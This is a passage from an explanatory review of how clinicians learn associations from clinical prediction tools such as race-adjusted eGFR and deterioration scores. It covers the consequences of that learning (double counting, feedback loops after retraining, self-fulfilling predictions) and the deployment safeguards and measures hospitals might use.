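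The adjustment came from the studies behind the 2009 equation, in which Black participants' kidneys filtered 16 per cent faster on average than those of other participants with the same age, sex and creatinine. Critics doubted that this average should apply to every Black patient. Thomas Sequist of Harvard Medical School objected that the equation came from a few thousand people and was being applied to millions, according to MDedge's *Dropping race-based eGFR adjustment gains traction in U.S.* (2020). *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* notes that it is also unclear whether the adjustment is useful outside the United States.

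The adjustment also has defenders. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the older equations led to the same treatment recommendations, for Black patients and others, as direct measurement of kidney function would have. The race-free equation of 2021 underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others. So the association may have been accurate on average, and the disagreement is partly about whether to base an individual's care on a group average.

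The adjustment mattered most near a fixed threshold. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient with an eGFR of 18 before the adjustment had 20.9 after it, so he could not start building up waiting time until his kidneys got worse.

### What clinicians saw, and what changed

The laboratory at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, a health system in Oregon and Washington, did not know patients' race, so from 2004 it printed two eGFR values with every creatinine result, one for a Black patient and one for anyone else. The clinician had to choose between them. For *Clinician's use of automated reports of estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2012), Smith, Schneider and colleagues interviewed 19 clinicians there. Most found the reports helpful, though one complained of having to read both values every time.

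The display was well suited to teaching the association. Each time a patient's kidneys were clearly impaired, the clinician saw two numbers side by side, and the one for a Black patient was always about a fifth higher. Values above 60 appeared only as ">60", so the clinician didn't see the ratio in healthier patients. The adjustment is also simple enough to apply in one's head. When Mass General Brigham in Boston removed it from its reports in 2020, its leaders evidently thought some staff might still apply it themselves, because they sent a message discouraging this.

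*Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) studied Stanford's switch to the race-free equation in December 2021. Among 547,194 patients, 24,373 were recorded as Black. Their eGFR values fell by 10 per cent on average, and 18 per cent of their measurements moved to a more severe stage of kidney disease. Yet doctors referred them to kidney specialists no more often than before. The estimated rate was 34 referrals per 10,000 patients each quarter, compared with 38 if the old equation had stayed in use.

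Doctors may have kept raising Black patients' eGFR values in their heads, but there are simpler explanations for why referrals didn't detectably change. Most of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, and doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure before referring anyone. For patients not recorded as Black, the new equation raised eGFR by 5 per cent and referrals didn't detectably change either, although doctors had no adjustment to remember for them. This suggests that small shifts in eGFR have little effect on referrals. The estimated change in referrals for Black patients is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 43 per cent to a rise of 23 per cent.

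Removing the adjustment had a much clearer effect where a fixed rule applied. From 2023, American transplant centres had to recalculate the waiting time of Black patients already on their lists. Staff could apply the new equation to old laboratory results without changing their judgement of any patient. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 109 of 274 eligible patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time. Another 104 gained nothing because the centre could not find the old results it needed.

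Lung tests went through a similar change. A patient blows into a machine, and software compares the amount of air with the amount predicted for a healthy person. Race-specific equations predicted less air for Black people, so the same breath looked healthier. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation for everyone, which *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* describes as a weighted average of the race-specific ones. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports the effect in 8,431 people. The share whose results suggested restricted lungs rose from 26.8 to 37.5 per cent among Black people and fell from 22.6 to 18.0 per cent among White people.

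### Did clinicians keep adjusting for race?

No study appears to have shown that clinicians kept the association after the software dropped it. The Stanford study measured referrals, which depend on too many other things to show whether they did. A kidney specialist told MDedge that some clinicians "have a hard time letting the race modifier go", but this is an anecdote, and she may have meant that they disagreed with the change.

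An experiment on lung surgery offers some evidence that surgeons do not strongly adjust race-neutral scores for race in their heads. Researchers randomly assigned 225 surgeons to different versions of a lung cancer case, according to ConsultantLive. The patient's predicted lung function after surgery was 49 per cent of normal by the equation for African Americans and 42 per cent by the race-neutral one. Surgeons shown race-neutral scores were more likely to remove a smaller part of a Black patient's lung, Scientific American reports. If they had fully corrected the score, they would have treated 42 as 49 and made the same choices in both versions. They may still have corrected it partly, which would have made the difference smaller. The smaller operation is less likely to cure some cancers, so removing the race adjustment from the equation can also harm patients.

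Clinicians' opinions on race-specific spirometry equations have changed quickly. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed 66 clinicians in 2024, nearly all of them academic lung specialists. Only 9 per cent wanted to keep using race-specific equations alone, whereas most clinicians in a 2021 survey had favoured them. Those whose laboratory had already switched were much more likely to support race-neutral equations. They may have come to accept what their software showed them, or they may have pressed for the switch themselves.

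These answers don't show how the specialists judge patients. Someone can reject an adjustment in principle and still feel that a certain value is "fine for a Black patient". Only about half of the specialists correctly answered two questions on how Black and White patients' results would compare under the old and new equations.

A direct test would use written cases with race-free eGFR values that differ only in the patient's race. If clinicians who had used the old reports rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than other patients' at the same eGFR, and recently trained colleagues did not, the association would have persisted after the software changed. But the clinicians might have learned it in medical school rather than from the software, because medical schools also taught these adjustments explicitly, as *Students' perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* points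 out. Comparing clinicians whose laboratories had printed both values with those whose laboratories had printed only one would help separate the two influences.

### Can experts catch the error first?

Supporters of interpretable models, whose workings a person can read, reply that experts can remove a misleading signal before any clinician learns it. They have good reason not to rely on accuracy tests, which can miss such a signal. Testing a model at a second hospital would probably reveal a dependence on shoulder position, but it would probably miss the asthma rule, because the second hospital is likely to treat asthmatics intensively too, so the prediction would also be accurate there.

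Caruana and colleagues built an interpretable model from one of the project's old data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. It has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the risk of death, β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. An expert can inspect every curve and delete or redraw it. The model was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they tried on the same data, so interpretability cost nothing here.

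The newer model also contained the asthma pattern, along with two similar ones. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, perhaps because these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers of the 1990s had not recognised either of these patterns, although they knew about asthma and were worried about similar problems. Either their readable models did not contain the two patterns, or nobody noticed them. The newer model made them visible, which supports the case for interpretability, but they had gone unrecognised for about twenty years.

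Experts are also more likely to question a curve that contradicts what they know. The lower risk for patients without a urea measurement looked reasonable to Caruana and colleagues, who explained it and didn't question it further. It is reasonable as a prediction, but a clinician could still learn from it that untested patients are safe. And there may be too many curves to check. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, but a model of hospital readmission in the same paper had more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues concede that experts can't examine so many carefully.

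An expert who finds a bad curve and redraws it has to guess the right shape, because the records don't show how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic at home. Deleting asthma and refitting the model may not be enough either, because removing one feature can change the curves for related ones. Wheezing, for example, was also among the 46 features and could take over some of asthma's misleading effect.

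Grote, who defends interpretable models, accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings. The evidence also doesn't show how often experts catch misleading signals. The pneumonia project is a single case, reported by people who build interpretable models. To measure how often experts catch such signals, researchers would have to plant known errors, some of them medically plausible, in interpretable models and count how many the experts removed.

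Clinicians on a ward are less able than experts reviewing a model to spot a misleading association. A doctor who reads "asthma: lowers risk" has nothing at the bedside to check it against, whereas the radiologists in the brain tumour experiment had the scan in front of them. If the screen showed only a total risk based on 46 features, she might never notice what asthma contributed, so an explanation that no expert has reviewed would make the misleading association easier for her to learn.

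## Calculations and simulations of what follows once clinicians have learned a signal

A clinician can learn a sound association from an accurate tool and still judge patients less accurately, if she goes on using the tool as though she hadn't learned it. Her learning also affects the results when a hospital evaluates the tool, and what the next model learns from the hospital's records. Trials have rarely measured these effects, so most of the evidence comes from calculations and simulations, and its reliability depends on their assumptions.

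### Double counting

Suppose 10 per cent of a ward's patients deteriorate. Fast breathing occurs in 60 per cent of the patients who deteriorate and 15 per cent of those who don't, so its *likelihood ratio* is 60/15, or 4. To find the risk for a patient who breathes fast, one converts the starting risk to odds, multiplies by 4 and converts back.

| Step | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before counting his breaths | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11 | 10% |
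| After counting the signal once | 0.11 × 4 = 0.44 | 0.44 / 1.44 = 31% |
| After counting it again | 0.44 × 4 = 1.78 | 1.78 / 2.78 = 64% |

Among 1,000 patients, 195 breathe fast and 60 of those deteriorate, so a fast-breathing patient has a 31 per cent risk of deteriorating. A nurse who has learned this signal raises her own estimate to 31 per cent at the bedside. If she then treats the tool's warning as new evidence, she raises her estimate to 64 per cent, which is too high because the tool issued the warning in response to the same fast breathing.

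She may have used the tool this way since it arrived. In her first week, before she knew what fast breathing meant, she started at 10 per cent, added the tool's evidence and correctly arrived at 31 per cent. The same habit became a mistake once she had learned the signal.

Suppose a nurse instead averages her own estimate with the tool's. In her first week, she averages her 10 per cent with the tool's 31 per cent and gets about 20 per cent, which is too low. After she has learned the signal, her own estimate is also 31 per cent, so the average is correct. The harm from double counting therefore depends on how clinicians combine a tool's output with their own judgement, and on whether they change their method as they learn.

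Double-counting a reassuring signal makes the estimated risk too low. In this example, normal breathing lowers a patient's risk from 10 to 5 per cent, but a nurse who factors it in twice puts the risk at 2.4 per cent. Colleagues' opinions can add to the error. A doctor who measures the patient's breathing rate, reads the tool's warning and hears that the nurse is worried may think that three sources agree. If all three rely on breathing rate and she treats them as independent, she puts the risk at 88 per cent.

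Good explanations could add to the problem. Some participants in a workshop reported by Bhatt and colleagues defined explainability partly as bringing a user's mental model closer to the model's behaviour. The better an explanation does this, the less independent the user's judgement is of the tool, so their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

The sound method is to start from the tool's risk and adjust it only for information the tool doesn't use. If the tool gives a risk of 31 per cent and the patient has grey skin, which doubles the odds among patients with the same readings, his risk is 47 per cent. To do this, the nurse has to know which inputs the tool uses and notice which of her own impressions come from them.

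### Shrinking added value

Absorption can also make a good tool look worse in an evaluation. Suppose 100 patients on a ward deteriorate each year. When the tool arrives, nurses recognise 50 in time without it and 80 with it, so it adds 30. Two years later, the nurses have learned many of its associations and recognise 70 without it. They still recognise 80 with it because its accuracy hasn't changed, but comparing results with and without the tool now shows a benefit of only 10.

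This calculation is the same as the one for contamination between trial arms, except that the contamination happens over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, notes that an accurate model can be clinically ineffective if it duplicates information clinicians already have. In this example, clinicians have the information because they learned it from the model.

The smaller benefit can be a success, because nurses now recognise 20 more patients than they used to even when the tool is off. But the tool may no longer be worth the interruptions. If it raises 300 alerts a year, the ward at first deals with 10 alerts for each additional patient recognised, and later with 30.

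But a hospital that removes the tool could lose more than the comparison suggests, because the evaluation measured only what current staff would lose. Without the tool, current staff recognise 70 patients, while nurses who had never seen it would recognise 50. If a quarter of the nurses leave each year and their replacements have never seen the tool, the number recognised falls to 65 after one year and to about 61 after two. The hospital could avoid this decline by teaching new nurses the signal directly.

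A shrinking benefit is therefore good news only if unaided performance has risen. The gap between aided and unaided performance would also narrow if nurses began to ignore the alerts and performance with the tool fell to 60. Deskilling would widen the gap, as it may have done in the Polish colonoscopy centres. To tell these cases apart, a hospital needs to measure performance with and without the tool, and it needs a record of how its staff performed before the tool arrived.

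### When treatment changes the records

When clinicians learn a signal and act on it effectively, the signal predicts the outcome less well. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate.

The size of the change depends on how many patients clinicians treat and how well the treatment works:

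recorded risk = untreated risk × (1 − a × e)

where a is the share of patients with the signal whom clinicians treat, and e is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. In the formula for the invented ward at the start, a patient who takes 28 breaths a minute has a risk of 27 per cent, and one who takes 24 has a risk of 12 per cent. If nurses act on half the patients at 28 and prevent half of the deteriorations among them, the recorded risk at 28 falls to 20 per cent, and the association weakens. If they act on four fifths and prevent three quarters, it falls to 11 per cent. Provided that nobody treats the patients at 24, the association has now reversed, and faster breathing looks slightly safer in the new records.

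This is how asthma came to look protective in the pneumonia data, except that here clinicians produced the pattern by acting on what they had learned from the tool. If developers refit the model to the new records, a nurse new to the ward will see a patient at 28 scored as in no more danger than one at 24. If she and her colleagues believe the score and stop treating patients at 28, more of those patients will deteriorate, and the original association will reappear in the records.

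A hospital can also draw the wrong conclusion about a model without refitting it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to its warnings with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent many of the predicted crises. The model then appears to overestimate the risk, and doctors may stop trusting it.

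### Simulated retraining

Developers usually respond to a model's declining accuracy by retraining it on recent data. This can work well when nobody has acted on the predictions. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers ran a model over six years of past records. Retraining it every six months raised its mean AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. (AUC is the share of pairs, one patient with the outcome and one without, in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient with the outcome.)

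In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. They used the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, in which roughly 10 per cent of patients died. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The records then show the prediction as correct, and the next version of the model learns from it.

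Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die under normal care, and a model raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of the other 900. If doctors always believe the model, the records will contain 280 deaths instead of 100. If they believe half the alarms, there will be 190.

In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, the false alarm rate kept rising with successive updates when doctors trusted the model completely. A logistic regression's AUC stayed stable because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed. But the cutoff for predicting death moved, so the model wrongly predicted that more and more patients would die. When doctors followed the model only some of the time, the false alarm rate rose more slowly.

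Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. It assumes that every wrongly flagged patient dies if the doctor believes the prediction, though few hospitals would withdraw treatment on a prediction alone. It also covers only decisions in which a warning leads to less care.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, studied the more common case in which a warning leads to more care. They simulated successful care in 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston by changing some recorded outcomes. If the model correctly predicted a death and the simulated doctors prevented it, the record changed from "died" to "survived". They set each model's cutoff so that it flagged 90 per cent of patients who had the outcome, then measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it did not flag.

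| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a mortality model once after doctors have used it | 9–39% of specificity |
| Developers build a mortality model after doctors have used a kidney-injury model | 8–15% of specificity |
| Doctors use both models at once | 1–28% of effective accuracy |

These are relative losses. An earlier version of the paper, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the underlying figures. In one simulation, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after a single retraining, so false alarms per 100 survivors rose from 56 to 73. Doctors had prevented only 5 per cent of the deaths the model correctly predicted.

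The loss was large given how few patients were saved, possibly because the simulation also assumed that 1 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died from neglect by staff. To catch 90 per cent of deaths, a model needs a cutoff low enough to include some patients who looked fairly safe, so even a few extra deaths among such patients could force the cutoff down and produce many more false alarms. Performance also varied a lot from one retraining to the next, so the average fall in specificity across all the retrainings, from 0.60 to 0.48, is probably a better guide than the largest single drop.

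Using the kidney model made the later mortality model worse because preventing kidney injury also prevented some deaths. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed kidney injury. When doctors prevented half the kidney injuries that the kidney model correctly predicted, 185 of those 404 deaths disappeared from the records, although the patients had looked just as ill on arrival.

The loss when doctors use both models at once depends heavily on Vaid and colleagues' assumption that a prediction becomes invalid once doctors have acted on the other model's prediction for the same patient. They reasoned that treatment would have changed the patient's condition, but some treatments change it very little, so a prediction might still be useful afterwards.

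### Predictions that make themselves true

A good model looks bad when treatment prevents the outcomes it predicted, and a harmful treatment policy can make a model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model of six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

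In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 per cent of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 per cent survive with radiotherapy and 30 per cent without it. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 per cent of all patients survived and the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy. Overall survival falls to 50 per cent, but the AUC rises to 0.70 because the difference in survival between the two groups is now larger.

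Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment. The hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. Under these assumptions, a change in AUC can accompany either better or worse patient outcomes.

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Whom the hospital treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
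|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

In their numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised AUC by more than 0.1. This didn't require the treatment's effect to vary widely between patients, and it happened even when the treatment was beneficial on average.

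They also proved that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then using it has not changed outcomes. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the patients given a risk of 30 per cent have the outcome. Either the doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed the treatment only of patients for whom it has no effect. A hospital should therefore expect a well-calibrated tool to lose some of its calibration if using it changes outcomes.

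Retraining can lock in a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance, so the hospital doesn't offer them ECMO, and they die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it gives such patients no chance of survival. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the records can't show this because none of these patients received it.

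Absorption could keep such a policy going after the hospital withdraws the model. An oncologist who has learned that fast tumour growth means a poor prognosis may go on withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours without the model. These patients will then die early, which will seem to confirm her judgement. If the hospital compares survival just before and just after it switches the model off, it will find no difference and may conclude that the model did no harm.

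### What the logs miss

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed corrections depend on this information (I.M. Matters, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). Even complete records may not be enough. In the simulations, Vaid and colleagues knew exactly which predictions doctors had acted on, but neither leaving those patients out nor giving the new model information about them fully restored performance.

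Once clinicians have absorbed a tool's signal, records of the tool's use miss some of its influence on care. Software can log that a nurse opened the risk score at 2.14 am, but not that she called a doctor on another ward because she remembered that fast breathing was a warning sign. Suppose that 200 patients have the signal, that 30 per cent of them would deteriorate without treatment, and that treatment halves this risk. Staff consult the tool for 100 of them and treat them all, so 15 per cent deteriorate. Nobody opens the tool for the other 100, but clinicians treat 60 of them from memory, so 21 per cent deteriorate.

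Because log entries are missing, a developer who drops the 100 logged patients, believing that the rest are unaffected, will estimate the untreated risk at 21 per cent instead of 30. For the same reason, a manager who compares the two groups will conclude that the tool lowers risk by 6 percentage points, when treating patients who have the signal lowers it by 15.

Adam and colleagues tested a correction that needs no log of who consulted the tool. When they updated the model, they left out every patient it had flagged, and this worked almost as well as knowing which outcomes were false. Developers could do the same for patients whose doctors never opened the tool, by running the model on those patients' stored data. But the method discards most of the patients who had the outcome, who are the most useful for training the model. It also assumes that the model flags everyone whose care changed,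 but a nurse who goes by breathing rate alone will treat some patients the full model would not flag.

Another approach, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention, is to predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. Absorption causes fewer problems here, because developers need to know which treatment the patient received but not whether the clinician was prompted by the tool or by memory. However, developers also need data on similar untreated patients, who become rare once every clinician has learned to act on the signal. Hospitals also don't record everything clinicians do in response, such as checking on a patient more often.

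### The clinician's estimate as an input

A hospital can capture some of the information missing from the logs by asking clinicians for their estimate before the tool shows its output. Some models also use this estimate as an input. *Enhancing the diagnosis of functionally relevant coronary artery disease with machine learning* (Bock, Walter and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 3,522 patients in Basel with suspected narrowing of the heart's arteries. The cardiologist marked the probability of disease on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent after an exercise or drug stress test, but before seeing the heart scan. A logistic regression then combined this estimate with the outputs of two machine-learning models.

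The cardiologists' estimates had an AUC of 0.64, the better of the two models had 0.71, and the estimates and both models combined had 0.74. The cardiologists may have noticed something that the models did not capture, although part of the small gain could come from combining the two models.

Bock and colleagues fitted the combination to estimates by cardiologists who had not learned from its output. If cardiologists come to share the models' associations, the software itself will start double counting. In a simplified form with one model, the combined score is

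ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × M + c × D

where p is the probability of disease, M is the model's evidence, D is the doctor's and a, b and c are fitted constants. If the doctor absorbs a share k of the model's evidence, D becomes D + k × M, and the total weight on M rises from b to b + c × k. With a b of 0.6, a c of 0.4 and a k of 0.5, the model's evidence counts for a third more than it should. Asking for the doctor's estimate before she sees the output doesn't prevent this, because she already carries the association in her head.

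A different error could lead doctors to miss disease. The cardiologists in Basel tended to overestimate risk, and the regression corrects for this. If doctors scanned everyone with a risk of at least 10 per cent, using the combined score instead of the cardiologists' estimates could have avoided about 25 scans per 100 patients. But if cardiologists learn from the tool to give lower estimates, as the Pennsylvania physicians did for strep throat, the software will go on correcting a bias they no longer have. It will then rate some patients' risk too low, and some who need a scan won't get one.

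Developers could refit the constants periodically as the cardiologists' estimates change. To do that, they would need to know which patients had the disease, including among those with low scores. If doctors stop scanning those patients because their scores are low, the hospital will have no scan results to check whether the scores are wrong.

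## Designing deployment for clinicians who learn

A hospital can't stop its staff learning from a tool they use every day, but it can influence what they learn and test whether they have learned it. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The evidence for such measures is limited. Researchers have tested a few, mostly on students and online volunteers, by comparing people's later unaided judgement with and without the measure. Others are inferred from experiments that tested something else, and the rest are only proposals.

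### Choosing what to display

Before launch, developers and clinicians can ask, for each signal on the screen, what would happen if a nurse remembered it and acted on it by itself on a ward without the tool. This check is only a proposal, but the misleading signals described earlier suggest what it should look for. Breathing rate would pass, because a nurse who acts on it gives more care to patients who need it. Asthma in the pneumonia model would fail, because a doctor who acts on it takes away the treatment that made asthma look safe. Body temperature falls in between, because risk rises at both high and low temperatures and a nurse may learn only one of these.

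Developers can run part of this check on stored records. If they expect nurses to learn the crude rule "worry above 24 breaths a minute", they can apply it to last year's patients and see which ones it would have missed. The rule might find most patients with pneumonia but few of those who had too much morphine, which slows breathing. This would not expose the asthma error, because that error looks accurate in the records. Someone also has to ask how doctors treated the patients who had the signal.

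A signal that fails the check can still be useful to the model. The hospital can show it with a note on its limits or leave it off the screen, but leaving it off does little to protect against misuse if clinicians can learn the signal from the scores alone, as students did from the reduced lung display. If acting on the signal would harm patients, the developers need to change the model, or the hospital needs to stop using the model for that decision.

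Some hospitals could add this question to a review they already run. Banner Health, an American hospital system, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

### What each measure costs

Once the tool is running, a hospital can ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the prediction, tell them what happened to their patients, display a signal's limits next to it, or schedule some cases for clinicians to assess without the tool. Published figures on the downsides of these measures in clinical use are hard to find, so the table uses an invented ward with 30 nurses and 1,000 patients a year. Staff open the risk score ten times per patient. As in the earlier example, 100 patients deteriorate, and nurses recognise 50 of them in time without the tool and 80 with it.

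| Measure | Evidence that it improves unaided judgement | Staff time per year | Missed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate before every score (20 seconds) | Tested, no benefit found | 56 hours | None, but the score comes later |
| Monthly report on patients' outcomes (10 minutes per nurse) | Tested, results unclear | 60 hours | None |
| Note on a signal's limits (3 seconds per view) | Inferred | 8 hours | Patients for whom nurses wrongly discount the signal |
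| Tool off for one patient in ten | Inferred | None | 3 of the 100 deteriorating patients |
| Written cases without the tool (20 cases, twice a year) | Inferred | 20 hours | None |

Asking for the clinician's judgement first, a popular safeguard, has done badly as a way of teaching. People who answered first in the nutrition experiments learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes a larger study in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. One group saw an AI's verdict straight away. Another saw the evidence and had to commit to a judgement before seeing the same verdict. About eight days later, 474 participants returned and judged 16 new claims without the AI. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth lower in the group that had judged first (odds ratio 0.79,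 95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The study gives no sign that judging first improved learning, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the two groups also differed in how much feedback they got and whether they could revise their answers, and the AI was always right.

Recording the clinician's estimate before she sees the score is still useful, because it lets the hospital track how she judges patients over time. Asking once per patient instead of at every view would cut the time this takes on the invented ward from 56 hours to under six. However, the estimates won't stay independent of the tool. In the face experiment, people's first answers drifted towards the AI's, even though they gave them before seeing the AI's answer.

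Outcome feedback can reinforce a clinician's error, even though it seems like a way to correct it. Students who received feedback did better on the hidden criterion, but possibly only because they answered "positive" more often. Physicians who saw sixty outcomes still believed in a worthless classification. Hospitals that report outcomes should therefore group patients by treatment. A doctor who reads that most of her asthmatic patients survived pneumonia would then also see that nearly all of them went to intensive care.

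A note beside the signal can give the same information at the moment of use, for example "risk is low because asthmatics usually get intensive care". The evidence for such notes is indirect. In the brain tumour experiment, explanations seem to have protected radiologists from learning a bad system's errors, but they described the system's reasons, not its limits. The note should probably name the patients it applies to. Volunteers in the coloured-cell experiments could estimate an AI's error rate almost correctly without knowing which samples it got wrong, so a nurse can do little with a general warning such as "this tool can make mistakes". Clinicians may also stop reading a note after seeing it many times.

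Periods without the tool are meant to keep old skills in use. The argument comes partly from aviation, where Trattner recounts that pilots' rarely practised skills declined in automated cockpits, especially cognitive ones such as navigation. On a ward, nurses miss more deteriorating patients during these periods. If the tool is off for one patient in ten, ten of the 100 deteriorating patients are without it, and nurses recognise five of them instead of the eight they would recognise with it. Once nurses have learned enough to recognise 70 in 100 unaided, they miss one extra patient under the same schedule instead of three. The harm is therefore greatest on wards where staff depend most on the tool.

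Trattner advises against withholding help from real, high-stakes decisions and suggests using simulations or past cases instead. Written cases avoid the harm to patients and take little time, though a nurse may concentrate harder on a written case than she does on a night shift. The answers to the cases have to come from something other than the tool, because a nurse who has absorbed an error will only rehearse it if nothing corrects her.

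### When a model changes or goes away

Hospitals usually tell staff when they update software, but telling a nurse that the new version is more accurate doesn't help her decide which habits to drop. A useful notice would name the association, the reason it was wrong and the patients affected. For the earlier example of drowsy patients, it might begin, "Until March, the score was too low for drowsy patients with normal breathing, who can be in serious danger."

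Clinicians need the same kind of notice when a model moves to a new hospital. If the new hospital takes blood from everyone at 4 am, staff who move with the model need to know that an early blood test no longer suggests a doctor was worried. Notifying clinicians is harder when a model is retired, because its screen is no longer there to display a correction. Clinicians also change jobs, so the hospital would need a record of who used which version and a way to reach those who have left.

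No study appears to have tested whether such notices work on clinicians who have learned the old association. Mass General Brigham's message to staff about the race adjustment was such a notice, but no published work seems to have measured whether staff complied. Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments suggest that warning people about AI errors can reduce how much bias they acquire, but removing a bias they already have is a different task.

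The nearest evidence on removing a learned association comes from Corbett and Tangen's experiment on false beliefs about psychology. One group read textbook passages, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out gave accurate information without naming or refuting the false belief. The other group talked with an AI that addressed the belief directly, and this weakened the belief more. That gives some support to naming the old association in the notice, though the conversation was also personal and interactive, which may explain some of the difference. Average belief then rose again in both groups over two months, which is a reason to repeat the notice.

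Even a clear notice may not be enough. The medical students who diagnosed coloured cells already knew the correct rule, and they still repeated the AI's error. A nurse who reads the correct rule in an email may also keep using the old one until she has practised judging drowsy patients. Researchers could test this cheaply with the coloured-cell task. After switching the AI off, they could give one group a general notice, another a notice that names the fault, and a third the same specific notice with ten practice samples, then test everyone that day and a week later.

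### Two numbers for what a tool leaves behind

To know whether any of this works, a hospital has to measure what its staff have learned. Trattner proposed two quantities for people checking online claims, and they also suit clinicians.

- The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* is later unaided accuracy after using the tool, minus later unaided accuracy after some comparison activity.
- The *Tool-Removal Cost* is current accuracy with the tool on, minus current accuracy with it off.

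Despite its name, the removal cost measures only how much the tool adds today, not how much skill has been lost. The table gives both quantities for the invented ward, where nurses who have never had the tool recognise 50 of 100 deteriorating patients.

| Situation | Recognised, tool on | Recognised, tool off | Transfer effect | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses have just started using the tool | 80 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
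| Nurses have learned its associations | 80 | 70 | +20 | 10 |
| Nurses have begun to ignore its alerts | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Nurses have lost some of their own skill | 80 | 40 | −10 | 40 |

The second and third rows have the same removal cost, so a hospital needs both numbers to tell a success from a failure.

The transfer effect depends on what the comparison group did. In Trattner's example, people who practised with an AI later score 70 per cent unaided, people who practised without one also score 70, and people who didn't practise score 60. Practising with the AI therefore has a transfer effect of 10 points compared with no practice, and zero compared with ordinary practice. For a ward, the comparison with ordinary practice is usually the relevant one, because nurses without the tool still see patients.

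Measuring both quantities requires randomisation, which is easy to get wrong. In the study of health claims, people always judged the first four test claims with the AI and the last four without it. Tiredness could therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy, which was 19 points in one group and 28 in the other, and Trattner does not count either figure as a removal cost. A hospital could use written cases and randomise which ones each nurse sees with the tool. It would then test her on new cases without the tool after a week or two, and again after some months. It would also need a comparison group of nurses who haven't had the tool, perhaps from the wards due to get it last. The first test can itself teach people something, so Trattner suggests that a random part of each group should skip it.

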